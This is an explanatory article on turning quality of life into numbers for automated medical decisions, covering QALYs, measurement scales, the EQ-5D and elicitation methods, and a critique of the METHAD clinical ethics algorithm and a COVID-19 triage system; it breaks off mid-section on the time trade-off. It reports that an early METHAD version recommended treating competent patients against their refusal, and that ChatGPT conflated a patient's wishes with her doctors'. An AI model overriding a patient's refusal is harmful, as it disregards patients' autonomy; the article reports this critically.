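# Measuring Quality of Life for Automated Decisions

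## Quality of life as a number in a decision

Quality of life is how good a person's life is for that person, including its physical, mental and social aspects. Health economists have expressed it in numbers for about fifty years, mainly to compare treatments that have different kinds of benefits. Their standard unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines how long people live with how well they live. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) dates the term to the early 1970s and reports that using QALYs to weigh the costs of treatments against their benefits was first proposed in 1977. Software that advises on a treatment, or ranks patients for scarce care, can take the same kind of number as an input, and any error in the number then carries over into the software's output.

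Most medical questionnaires measure only health-related quality of life, the part of quality of life that depends on health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats health as one part of how well a life goes and finds it implausible that health is all that matters. A patient's friendships or faith may contribute greatly to how good her life is but not show up in a score based on questions about pain and walking.

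### When a ranking is not enough

Many treatment decisions don't require a number for quality of life. If one option gives a patient a longer and better life, she should take it, and nobody has to work out how much better it is. The decision becomes difficult when the option that gives her more time also gives her a lower quality of life.

Kidney failure in old age often presents that choice. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Dialysis may prolong life for older patients, but not by much* (2024) describes Georgia Outlaw, a 77-year-old who turned down dialysis after watching friends and relatives come home from it "weak and tired" three times a week. She also believed, mistakenly, that it would not lengthen her life. The article reports an analysis of records from more than 20,000 older US veterans. Over three years, patients who started dialysis right away lived 770 days on average, 77 more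 than those who never started. They also spent about 15 more days in hospitals, nursing homes or rehabilitation centres.

A patient and her doctor can talk that trade through without ever writing down a figure. A decision rule, meaning the formula or model that turns inputs into a recommendation, a ranking or an allocation, has to put time and quality into a common unit. The QALY does this with a number called a utility, which attaches to a health state (a description of someone's health as a fixed set of answers). A utility of 1 stands for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead; negative values are worse than dead. The formula adds up the time in each state, weighted by its utility:

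QALYs = (years in state A × utility of A) + (years in state B × utility of B) + …

Take a patient with kidney failure whose prospects are as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Option | Years | Utility | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| No dialysis | 2.5 | 0.90 | 2.25 |

On these figures, a rule that maximises QALYs recommends dialysis, because four years at a utility of 0.60 count as 2.4 years in full health. But dialysis stops being the better option once its utility falls below 2.25 ÷ 4 = 0.5625. Lowering one subjective number by 0.04 therefore reverses the recommendation, even though her kidneys and her survival are unchanged.

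Dialysis comes out ahead only if its utility, divided by the utility of life without it, exceeds the shorter lifespan divided by the longer one. Here the lifespan ratio is 2.5 ÷ 4, or 0.625, so dialysis can lower the patient's quality of life by over a third and still come out ahead. In the veterans' records the ratio is 693 ÷ 770, or 0.90. If those three-year averages covered all the time a patient had left, dialysis would come out ahead only if it lowered her quality of life by less than a tenth.

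How much dialysis extends life depends a great deal on the patient. *Outcomes of patients in a pre-dialysis clinic* reports that among patients under 80, median survival was 77.0 months for those who chose dialysis or a transplant and 35.5 months for those who chose conservative care, which manages symptoms without dialysis. Among patients over 80, the medians were 28.1 and 31.1 months. Patients chose their own treatment, so some of the gap in the younger group probably reflects differences between the patients who chose each option.

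A British randomised trial came closer to a fair comparison. Its protocol, *Preparing for responsive management versus preparing for renal dialysis*, describes a possible survival benefit that may come with a lower quality of life. The trial enrolled people aged 80 and over, and people aged 65 to 79 who were frail or had several illnesses. According to HealthDay's *Prep for Conservative Management, Dialysis Yield Similar Results in Older Patients* (2026), those who prepared for dialysis averaged 1.472 QALYs and those who prepared for conservative care averaged 1.354. After adjustment the gap was 0.147, and the researchers concluded that neither plan was superior. Only 28% of those who prepared for dialysis ever began it, as UA.News' *UK study finds no advantage to preparing for dialysis* reports, so the trial compared plans more than treatments. Still, the gap is about the size of the invented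 one, and with averages this close, the better choice depends heavily on how the individual patient values life on dialysis.

### What the number is meant to measure

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. This matters because someone measuring quality of life would ask different questions under each of the main accounts.

Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist measuring the dialysis patient's quality of life would ask her how she feels hour by hour, including during the exhausted evenings after treatment. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe one such measure, the U-index, which tracks the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would supply any experiences you like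 for the rest of your life. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against quickly dismissing hedonism on that ground, since hedonists can question where the intuition against plugging in comes from.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The measurer asks what she would choose, for instance how many months of life she would give up to be free of dialysis. Economists moved to this view partly because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, while choices can be observed. But people can want things out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he can't picture any other life. Outlaw's mistake about survival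 raises the same worry. The usual fix is to count only the desires of someone who knows the facts, but a measurer who does this must spend time informing people before asking them anything.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, the measurer checks which goods the patient has, such as whether she can see her friends, work and look after herself. Someone other than the patient could answer much of this. The usual objection is that whoever writes the list may include things the patient doesn't care about. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which an item counts only if the person also enjoys or wants it.

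The three accounts could give three different scores to a patient who feels fine for most of the week, badly wants to be free of the machine, and has lost her job because of the treatment schedule. Medical practice mixes the accounts. Standard questionnaires cover a fixed list of dimensions of health, much as a list theorist would, and economists then weight the answers by people's preferences. Turner and colleagues add that economic evaluations usually treat health itself as the goal, which is narrower than any of the three accounts. What gets measured also depends on what is easy to measure. Gabriel and colleagues point out that income is easy to record but a poor guide to how satisfied people are with their lives.

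### Describing a life and valuing it

"Moderate pain, no problems walking" describes a health state. Two people can agree that it fits them both but disagree about how bad it is to live that way. Converting the description into a utility requires elicitation, which is any procedure that uses questions or choices to get people to state or reveal how much they value something.

Stroke medicine shows how far a clinical grade can differ from a utility. Clinicians grade disability after a stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). *Identifying the Conditions for Cost-Effective Minimally Invasive Neurosurgery* lists the average utility of each grade, drawn from data on 4,479 patients with bleeding in the brain. Utility falls by about 0.10 from grade 0 to grade 1 (0.971 to 0.875), but by about 0.35 from grade 3 to grade 4 (0.553 to 0.199). Grade 5 has a utility of −0.186,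 below the 0 assigned to death. Using the grade itself to measure quality of life would therefore get the distances between grades wrong and rank grade 5 above death.

### What kind of number

The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked out a way to tell what a set of numbers can support. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing the information in them:

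- On an ordinal scale the numbers record only an order, as with the hardness of minerals. Any change that preserves the order is allowed.
- On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. One may multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit.
- On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is fixed too. One may only multiply, as in going from feet to inches.

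A conclusion that rests on the facts should hold under any allowed change of scale. Statisticians have long argued over how far this principle should govern data analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject Stevens's categories as a guide to analysis. The dialysis example does not depend on this debate, because the arithmetic is enough.

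Any rule that multiplies years by quality needs more information than a ranking of health states. If the utilities were only a ranking, we could square them, since squaring keeps their order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Dialysis would go from 0.60 to 0.36 and life without it from 0.90 to 0.81, so the totals would become 1.44 with dialysis and 2.025 without it. This would reverse the advice, even though the ranking of the states is the same.

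Equal intervals are not enough either if the zero can move. Subtracting 0.10 from both utilities makes the options tie at 2.00 QALYs each, and subtracting more makes dialysis the worse option. Critics of the QALY have emphasized this problem. *The National Pharmaceutical Council*, a polemic against the economic models used to price drugs, argues that utilities need a ratio scale with a true zero and no values below it. *Measurement, modeling and QALYs* objects that the zero is arbitrary and that scores on one widely used questionnaire run down to −0.59. Utilities are conventionally described, for example in *Health Technology Assessment Process for Oncology Drugs*, as lying on an interval scale with death at 0 and perfect health at 1.

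The critics are right that the zero must stay fixed, but they ask for more than the calculation needs. Death is the zero because the formula gives no credit for time after it. If someone lowers every utility by 0.10, death must also move, to −0.10, and the years spent dead then enter the sum. Over ten years, dialysis scores (4 × 0.50) + (6 × −0.10) = 1.40 and no dialysis scores (2.5 × 0.80) + (7.5 × −0.10) = 1.25, which preserves the original gap of 0.15. Stevens noted that calendar dates form an interval scale, while the periods between them form a ratio scale. A utility is like a period because it measures a state's distance from death, and it is negative when the state is rated worse than death. Whether people's answers place a state at that distance is an empirical question, and it depends on the task used to get the answers.

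Anchoring a utility well isn't enough to justify multiplying it by years of life. Turner and colleagues set out the further conditions that Pliskin and colleagues derived. The utility of dialysis must be the same whether it lasts four months or four years. A patient who would give up 40% of ten remaining years for full health must also give up 40% of one remaining year. And she must be indifferent between two more years for certain and a coin toss between four years and none, all in the same health. Studies of survival gambles consistently find that people depart from this last condition. A patient who wants above all to live until her granddaughter's wedding may reasonably reject the option with more expected QALYs.

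### Three uses of the number

A rule can use a utility to advise one person, choose between people, or set policy for a population, and the same error causes different harm in each case.

The QALY has been used longest in policy, which needs averages rather than any particular person's utility. In England, according to a study that Turner and colleagues cite, life expectancy at birth is 83.33 years for women and 79.67 for men. When those years are weighted by the average quality of life at each age, the totals are almost equal, at 68.24 for women and 68.21 for men.

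An average can hide differences between patients. Suppose the dialysis figures apply to 10,000 patients. On reflection, half would put life on dialysis at 0.80 and half at 0.40, and all would put life without it at 0.90. (These figures are invented too.) The average utility of dialysis is still 0.60. If a health service must give everyone the same treatment, dialysis yields 24,000 QALYs and no dialysis yields 22,500. The average gives both totals exactly, because its underestimates for half the patients offset its overestimates for the other half.

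Suppose software now uses the same average to advise each patient separately. The 5,000 patients whose true figure is 0.40 would get 1.60 QALYs with dialysis and 2.25 without it, so each loses 0.65 by following the advice. An opposite error in another patient's figure does not offset their loss. Advice based on each patient's own number would yield a total of 27,250 QALYs. That is 3,250 more than dialysis for everyone, and over twice the 1,500 gained by choosing the better uniform policy.

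A bigger survey would estimate the average more precisely, but it would not reduce the differences between patients. In the stroke data, the 95% confidence interval for the average utility of grade 3 runs from 0.521 to 0.586, and adding patients would only narrow that interval. Averaging also does not remove errors that all point the same way. If the questions inflate everyone's answer by 0.05, the true average for dialysis is 0.55 and the policy is wrong as well.

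A rule that advises one person should reflect her own judgement of her quality of life, which the people around her may misread. *Who Determines the “Quality” in “Quality of Life”?* (Gipe, 2022) describes Roger, a 75-year-old with Parkinson's disease who was bedbound, fed by tube and back in hospital every month or two. His clinicians asked whether they were benefiting him, but Roger said that he enjoyed life at his nursing home, with its staff and his family's visits, and wanted to go on living. Later, when he could no longer stay out of hospital long enough to return to that life, he and his family chose comfort care.

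Choosing between people adds the risk that treatment goes to the person who would gain less because of a measurement error. Suppose that two of the invented patients compete for one dialysis place, which goes to whoever would gain more QALYs. A patient recorded at 0.60 gains 0.15 and one recorded at 0.65 gains 0.35, so the second gets the place. If the first patient's true figure is 0.80, she would have gained 0.95. Such mistakes don't cancel out over many allocations, because a rule that picks the highest recorded gain tends to pick people whose numbers are too high. The comparison also assumes that 0.60 from one patient means the same as 0.60 from another.

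## The quality-of-life inputs of a clinical ethics algorithm

Hospitals often refer disputes over treatment to a clinical ethics committee, for instance when relatives want to continue a treatment that the doctors think can no longer help. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor), a proof of concept from the Technical University of Munich intended to automate part of that work. A user enters details of one patient and one proposed intervention, and METHAD returns a number from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour). Because each result applies to a single patient, errors in the recorded quality of life don't average out across patients.

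METHAD's design follows the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979: beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice in distributing care. It leaves out justice because Meier and colleagues found no consensus on what a fair distribution is. An expected improvement in quality of life counts towards beneficence, and an expected decline counts against the intervention under non-maleficence.

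### Twenty answers about one patient

Meier and colleagues looked for the variables that usually come up in committee discussions and chose twenty. They reasoned that too many complicated questions would cancel the advantage of using a computer, and that too few would make the advice too generic for the unusual cases committees see. This choice trades burden (the effort of answering) against fidelity (how closely the number matches the patient's own considered judgement). They don't report trying a longer or shorter form, so the accuracy lost by stopping at twenty is unknown.

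The user first describes the patient's present condition and its probable course without the intervention. An extra month of life or a small improvement in its quality may matter much more to one patient than to another. The user then enters the expected gains in life expectancy and quality of life, the possible losses, the likelihood of each gain and loss, and the patient's willingness to take the risk. Staff can fill in the form with or without the patient, but Meier and colleagues recommend involving the patient where the answers are subjective.

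A questionnaire can supply only some of the quality-of-life inputs. It records how the patient is now, but the expected gain also depends on a score for her future quality of life. Someone has to forecast that score, and the forecast can be wrong even if the patient has described her present life perfectly.

The user answers most questions by picking from a list, but enters the patient's preference between a longer life and a better one on a continuous slider. Meier and colleagues chose a slider to allow finer gradations, and they mention dialysis as a treatment that forces patients to choose between the two. But a slider position has no natural unit, so if a patient moves it most of the way towards quality, her doctor still doesn't know how many months of life she would give up to avoid dialysis.

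The slider can also cause the same preference to be counted twice. Suppose a patient says, in a task called the time trade-off, that ten years on dialysis would be as good to her as six years in full health. Her answer gives dialysis a utility of 0.6, which already reflects how much length of life she would give up for quality. If her doctor bases the quality-of-life entry on that utility and then sets the slider towards quality, her dislike of dialysis weakens the case for treatment through both inputs. A score that only adds up symptoms would not have this problem, so the proper use of the slider depends on which instrument produced the quality-of-life entry.

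The remaining questions concern autonomy. The user rates the patient's decision-making capacity on four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable", and records whether she is an adult. If her capacity is impaired, the user also rates how well any advance directive (written instructions for future care) fits the present decision, and how well a surrogate knows her wishes. When nobody knows what she would have wanted, the recommendation is meant to depend only on the entries for benefit and harm, so the estimates of quality of life matter most for patients who can't correct them.

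### One field for every questionnaire

METHAD relies on existing quality-of-life questionnaires. Meier and colleagues name three, the SF-36, the EQ-5D and the WHOQOL, and suggest entering the total score from whichever suits the case. They leave the choice open because each has different strengths, and such tools are usually most reliable when tailored to a particular illness. They add that the choice of method matters because outsiders often underrate the quality of life of people with disabilities.

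This is sensible advice for describing a patient, but it causes problems when the scores go into a formula, because the formula treats a 0.5 from one instrument as equal to a 0.5 from any other.

Two of the three instruments have no obvious total to enter. The SF-36 gives eight scores from 0 to 100, which researchers often condense into one physical and one mental summary. The short form of the WHOQOL gives four, including one for the person's surroundings. The user must choose one score or average several, and two users could reasonably do this differently for the same patient. The EQ-5D does produce a single utility, and the next section explains how.

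The zeros also have different meanings. A score of 0 on an SF-36 scale means that the patient gave the worst available answers to one group of questions. On the utility scale, 0 stands for death, and a scale from 0 to 1 excludes the negative values below it.

Two instruments with the same end points may still assign different values to the steps in between. We can test this with the stroke figures in the previous section. The modified Rankin Scale is not a quality-of-life questionnaire, but the arithmetic is the same for any two instruments. If a user rescales it evenly from 1 at grade 0 (no symptoms) to 0 at grade 6 (dead), each step is worth 0.17.

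| Improvement | Gain on the rescaled grade | Gain in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 to grade 3 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Grade 1 to grade 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

An entry of 0.17 could thus stand for a gain of 0.35 or of 0.10. Coarse answer options would hide small mismatches, but not one this large. Scores from different instruments must be converted to a common scale before they are entered in the same field, and Meier and colleagues give no rule for doing so.

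The algorithm's training data creates another mismatch. Meier and colleagues took their cases from published collections and set the value of each parameter themselves. They don't mention using any patient's questionnaire score. A doctor who uses an SF-36 score is therefore entering it into a formula fitted to the team's own readings of textbook cases.

### How the inputs become advice

METHAD combines its inputs in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes joined by weighted connections. Each node stands for a concept, such as the patient's capacity to decide or the principle of beneficence. Raising one node raises the other if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections.

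At every step, each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their connections and adds up the results. An S-shaped function then turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. A common choice is the logistic function:

new value = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−c × sum))

The constant c sets how steep the curve is. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle, and the value of the output node is the advice.

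In an example with invented figures, a node has two inputs, an improvement in quality of life of 0.6 and a gain in life expectancy of 0.4. The weights are 0.7 and 0.5, and c is 1. The sum is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.62, which the logistic function turns into 0.65. If the user lowers the quality-of-life input by a third, to 0.4, the sum falls to 0.48 and the output falls by only 0.03, to 0.62.

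The error can still change the advice. If we add a third input for harm, with a value of 0.8 and a weight of −0.7, and treat the result as the final advice, a quality of life of 0.6 gives a sum of 0.06 and an output of 0.51. A quality of life of 0.4 gives −0.08 and 0.48. In their evaluation, Meier and colleagues count any output of 0.5 or more as approval, so the lower entry turns a recommendation to treat into a recommendation not to. Lowering the quality input from 0.6 by 0.09 would have been enough. A steeper curve, with c at 5, moves the two outputs to 0.57 and 0.40, but the advice changes at the same point. Input errors matter more when a case is close to the threshold, and ethics committees presumably see many close cases.

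A node that added the size and likelihood of an improvement with equal weights could produce the same total for prospects with very different expected gains. A 10% chance of gaining 0.8 has an expected gain of 0.08, while a 50% chance of gaining 0.4 has an expected gain of 0.20, but size and likelihood add up to 0.9 in both cases. Multiplying them before they reach the node would solve this. The program must combine some answers beforehand anyway, because three principles and the output take up four of the 21 nodes, leaving at most 17 for twenty answers.

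A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution, set the weights. It starts with random sets of weights and runs the training cases through each. The sets whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers become the parents of a new generation, which mixes their weights and adds occasional random changes. The search ends when performance passes a fixed threshold or stops improving. Meier and colleagues preferred this kind of map to a deep neural network partly because it can learn from few cases and because an ethicist can check whether any weight makes sense.

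The METHAD team also copied cases and changed a single value in each copy, to show the algorithm which inputs should change the advice and which should not. This helps with a small dataset, but it means that METHAD's sensitivity to quality of life partly reflects the team's view of how much quality of life should matter.

### Agreement with the ethicists

The dataset has 69 cases, each labeled for or against the intervention. The published collections often suggested an answer. When they did not, the team's own ethicists judged what a committee would most likely decide.

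To test METHAD on cases outside its training data, Meier and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation. They split the cases three times into two thirds for training and one third for testing, keeping the mix of case types similar, and trained ten models on each split. Each model thus learned 54 weights from about 46 original cases. The models agreed with the labels in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. On the 0-to-1 scale, their outputs differed from the labels by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

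| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

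The low figures come from very few cases. There were only three mental health cases, one for each test set, so the 27% is weak evidence about mental health cases in general. The result for futile treatment, meaning treatment with little prospect of benefit, matters more here because disputes about such treatment often depend on whether the patient's life is worth prolonging for the patient. But nine cases are too few to show whether the quality-of-life inputs caused the errors.

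The overall 75% is also uncertain. With 69 cases, sampling error alone could move it by about ten percentage points either way. The figure is hard to interpret because Meier and colleagues don't report how a rule that always recommended the intervention would score. If three quarters of the labels favoured the intervention, that rule would score 75% too. Agreement is also a crude measure, since an output of 0.45 against a label of 0.6 counts as an error, while 0.55 against a label of 1.0 counts as a success.

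An early version of METHAD wrongly favoured treating competent patients against their will when they refused highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness declines a blood transfusion. Its outputs in such cases were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. Many training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy, few side effects and a good quality of life with a recommendation to treat, but too few showed a patient's refusal outweighing these benefits. Meier and colleagues fixed this by adding altered cases in which autonomy was decisive, and refusal became the category with the highest agreement.

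They found this error because the right answer was obvious. A similar error about quality of life would be harder to spot. If length and quality of life mostly rise together in the training cases, the algorithm can learn little about how to weigh one against the other, which is what the decision about the dialysis patient requires. Meier and colleagues discuss a related case. Without an input for a decline in quality of life, the algorithm would have learned to recommend treatment whenever the gain in years was large enough, even if the patient spent those years in severe pain.

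None of these figures measures whether the inputs were right. The ethicists and the algorithm worked from the same cases, so a mistake in describing the patient could lead both to the wrong recommendation. Roger, for example, enjoyed his life while his clinicians doubted that they were benefiting him. If the case file had put his quality of life at 0.2 when he would have said 0.7, the ethicists and the algorithm might both have advised against further treatment, and the evaluation would have counted their agreement as a success.

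To test the inputs, researchers could ask several clinicians and the patient to fill in the form separately, then measure how far the entries differ and how often the differences reverse the algorithm's advice. Meier and colleagues report no such comparison.

### What the critics said

On the project's website, *METHAD*, the team lists 26 individuals or groups who have commented on its work. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, come closest to addressing the problem of inputs. They object that the user has to supply subjective numbers, so the advice will depend on who fills in the form. Meier and colleagues concede a version of this when they note that some parameters are open to interpretation and call for care in choosing who enters the data. But two careful people will still enter different numbers if they disagree about what a patient's life is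 like.

Coin and Dubljević also see a bias towards intervention, for two reasons. METHAD's output has no neutral midpoint, and the algorithm counts good and bad outcomes separately while giving little room to other moral considerations. Treating outputs between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 as "no clear recommendation" would easily fix the first problem. Meier and colleagues already regard values near the middle as a signal to look more closely.

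The separate counting is a deeper problem because it can distort the advice in either direction, depending on the learned weights. If improvements in quality of life carry a weight of 0.7 and declines a weight of −0.5 (invented figures again), a treatment that raises quality by 0.2 in one respect and lowers it by 0.2 in another comes out slightly ahead. With weights of 0.5 and −0.7, it would come out slightly behind. Coin and Dubljević would give unknown information an explicit value of zero and let a machine decide only cases in which every consideration supports the same conclusion.

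Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, are more positive about the visible weights. A committee that rejects METHAD's advice can see where it disagrees and explain its own reasons better. But they doubt that the advice can be more accurate than a committee's. An algorithm that looks for lung cancer can outperform radiologists because it can learn from later tests, which reveal who already had cancer, including patients whose early scans the radiologists misread. METHAD learned only from the verdicts of committees and ethicists, so at best it can match them. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also consider the training cases rather obvious compared with the dispute over Charlie Gard, a child for whom the question was whether a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life was worth three months of painful intensive care.

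Their comparison with cancer suggests a use for the inputs that they don't discuss. No later test can show whether a committee's verdict was right, but patients who survive treatment can often say how good their lives are. Hospitals could use those reports to check and correct the quality-of-life forecasts without first settling any ethical dispute.

Another commentary, *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022), questions whether the training cases are representative. The METHAD team answered some critics in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), which separates criticism of how they built the system from the wider question of whether hospitals should use such systems.

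### Leaving justice out, or typing it in

Meier and colleagues left justice out of the algorithm, reasoning that fair distribution matters little in most discussions of individual cases and that any formula for it would build in contested political assumptions. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reject this decision in *Automating Justice*. They argue that social and economic conditions are closely connected to the other factors in a medical decision, and that the training data should include the values of patients, families and communities.

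The quality-of-life input weakens that defence. If users tend to underrate life with a disability, METHAD will more often advise against treating disabled patients, even though it never compares them with other patients. Leaving justice out of the formula means its designers don't have to choose a theory of fair distribution, but it doesn't prevent unequal treatment.

An earlier proposal does include distribution. *Whom Should Be Saved?* (Saadeh, Saadeh and Almobaideen, 2021) describes a system designed to rank COVID-19 patients for scarce resources such as ventilators. Clinicians enter four values between 0 and 1: the severity of the patient's condition, her "social value", her past use of the resource, and the evidence that she benefits from it. The system converts each number into a word, such as "low" for 0.3 or "high" for 0.8. It then applies rules that the designers wrote by hand and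 converts the result into a number that sets the patient's priority. This method is called fuzzy logic, and it allows a statement to be partly true. Unlike METHAD's map, the system does not learn from cases.

The algorithm does not use quality of life as an input. Saadeh and colleagues hold that hospitals should not exclude patients because of their age, race, disability or perceived quality of life. The algorithm's social value input measures how much other people depend on the patient. A nurse who is her family's only breadwinner might score 0.8, and a single nurse 0.5.

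The system lets clinicians rate a patient's social value freely, which goes well beyond giving health workers priority in a pandemic. There is a serious argument for that narrower policy, since a nurse who recovers can care for others. Under the system's rules, a patient who scores high on all four inputs gets "very high" priority, and one who scores high on three gets "high". Two patients who are equally ill and equally likely to benefit can therefore get different priorities because a clinician thinks one of them matters more to other people. Saadeh and colleagues cite a warning that assessing family ties in a crisis may turn into a judgement of social worth, yet they keep the input. They report no test of the system on real or invented patients.

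In both designs, a value of 0.8 entered by a clinician looks as precise as a laboratory result, but neither formula accounts for whether the clinician knew the patient well or was guessing.

### From numbers to descriptions

*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with ChatGPT, which takes a description of the case in ordinary language. It draws on a 2023 test in which other researchers asked ChatGPT about a woman in labour at 36 weeks who refuses a caesarean section despite a risk to herself and the baby. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles but recommended neither course.

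Meier says it handled beneficence and justice well but made grave mistakes elsewhere. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what her doctors would advise. It also treated overriding her wishes for her own sake as the same as overriding them for the baby's, although a competent adult may refuse treatment when only her own life is at stake. METHAD had also mishandled this kind of refusal before its repair.

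The chatbot in that test is more than three years old, and Meier cautions that one model's faults may not recur in its successors. The formats also differ too much for a numerical comparison. His judgement of METHAD is better supported. He considers agreement in 75% of unseen cases a good result for a pilot but far too low for clinical use. For now, he would use both kinds of system only for teaching and leave real decisions to people. His ideal tool would give a definite number and a written justification.

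For quality of life, descriptions have a clear advantage over METHAD's form. Roger's clinicians could report that he enjoys the company of the nursing home staff and his family's visits, without having to choose a questionnaire or convert its score. But they would lose the ability to see how much his quality of life counted. In METHAD, an ethicist can look up the weight on that input. A chatbot can explain its answer, but, as Meier points out, the explanation may not reflect what produced it. A more reliable check is to change only the sentence about how Roger feels about his life, ask again several times, and see whether the advice changes.

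## How questionnaire answers become a single score

METHAD's designers suggest three instruments, and only the EQ-5D, developed by the non-profit research foundation EuroQol, comes with a utility. A patient describes her health by choosing from fixed answers. A value set, which is a table or formula covering every possible set of answers, then converts hers into a utility. The judgement of how bad her state is comes from a survey in which other people imagined living in states like hers, not from the patient.

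### One patient's answers

The current adult version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five questions, covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five options, numbered from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems). Suppose the dialysis patient has slight problems walking, no problems washing or dressing, moderate problems with her usual activities, slight pain and moderate anxiety. Her answers form the profile 21323. Full health is 11111 and the worst state is 55555, according to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) from ISPOR, the professional society for health economists. The five questions allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 profiles.

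Anything about her health that doesn't fit those five answers is lost at this point. The form has no question about tiredness, which Georgia Outlaw had noticed in the friends and relatives who came home from dialysis. A tired patient can report trouble with her usual activities, but her tiredness then counts only as far as it limits them. The form also has no questions about sight, hearing, memory or sleep. Patients answer for the day they fill in the form, so someone who has dialysis on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays may have a worse profile on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

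The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, prefers the EQ-5D for adults because it wants the same measure in every evaluation. NICE's *CHTE methods review* (2020) acknowledges that the questionnaire does not suit every condition, and NICE's committees can consider other measures when there is evidence that the EQ-5D is unsuitable.

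Longer questionnaires lose less information but take longer to answer. The SF-36 has 36 questions, including some about energy and tiredness, and the short form of the WHOQOL has 26, including some about money, transport and personal relationships. Health economists have built a shorter instrument, the SF-6D, from some of the SF-36 questions so that they could attach utilities to it.

All of these forms fix the topics in advance. The Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL) lets the respondent choose them. She names the five areas of life that matter most to her, rates how each is going from 0 to 100, and divides a total weight of 1 among them:

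score = (weight of area 1 × rating of area 1) + … + (weight of area 5 × rating of area 5)

Suppose the dialysis patient names her family (rated 80, with a weight of 0.35), her independence (40, 0.25), her church (70, 0.15), her health (40, 0.15) and her garden (30, 0.10). Her score is 57.5, and nearly half of it comes from her family, which the EQ-5D doesn't measure. But the scale has no value for death, so 57.5 can't meaningfully be multiplied by years of life. Another patient may also score 57.5 on five quite different areas.

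### Ratings and gambles

To build a value set, interviewers have to get people to put numbers on health states. A rating scale is the quickest way. Respondents mark each state on a line from 0 to 100, and researchers then rescale the marks so that being dead scores 0 and full health scores 1:

utility = (rating of the state − rating of being dead) ÷ (rating of full health − rating of being dead)

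Someone who marks the dialysis state at 60 on the line, being dead at 10 and full health at 100 gives dialysis a utility of (60 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.56. Most people find this easy, but the respondent gives up nothing by answering, so it is unclear why her 0.56 should reflect how many years of life she would trade. People also tend to spread states out along the line and avoid its ends, so a state's rating depends partly on the other states they have just seen.

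In the standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in a given health state for certain and taking a treatment that gives full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies p until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If she would accept at most a 15% risk of death, p is 0.85, and the utility of the health state is also 0.85.

The justification comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on a formal footing in the 1940s. They assumed that a person can rank any two gambles, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Finally, mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, must not change which of them she prefers. For anyone who meets these conditions, it is possible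 to give each outcome a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. The numbers form an interval scale, so two of them are free. Setting full health at 1 and death at 0 determines the rest:

utility of the state = (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p

For a state worse than dead, the interviewer instead asks the respondent to choose between dying for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either full health or the bad state. If she is indifferent when the chance of full health is 0.3, then 0 = 0.3 + (0.7 × utility), and the state has a utility of −0.43.

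The theory clearly defines what the number means, but many people violate its conditions, especially the last one. Small risks are especially difficult because people often treat a 1% risk of death as much more than half as bad as a 2% risk.

### Trading years

The time trade-off avoids probabilities. The interviewer describes ten years in the state, followed by death, and looks for the shorter time in full health that the respondent considers just as good. If that time is x years, the QALY formula gives 10 × utility = x × 1, and therefore:

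utility = x ÷ 10

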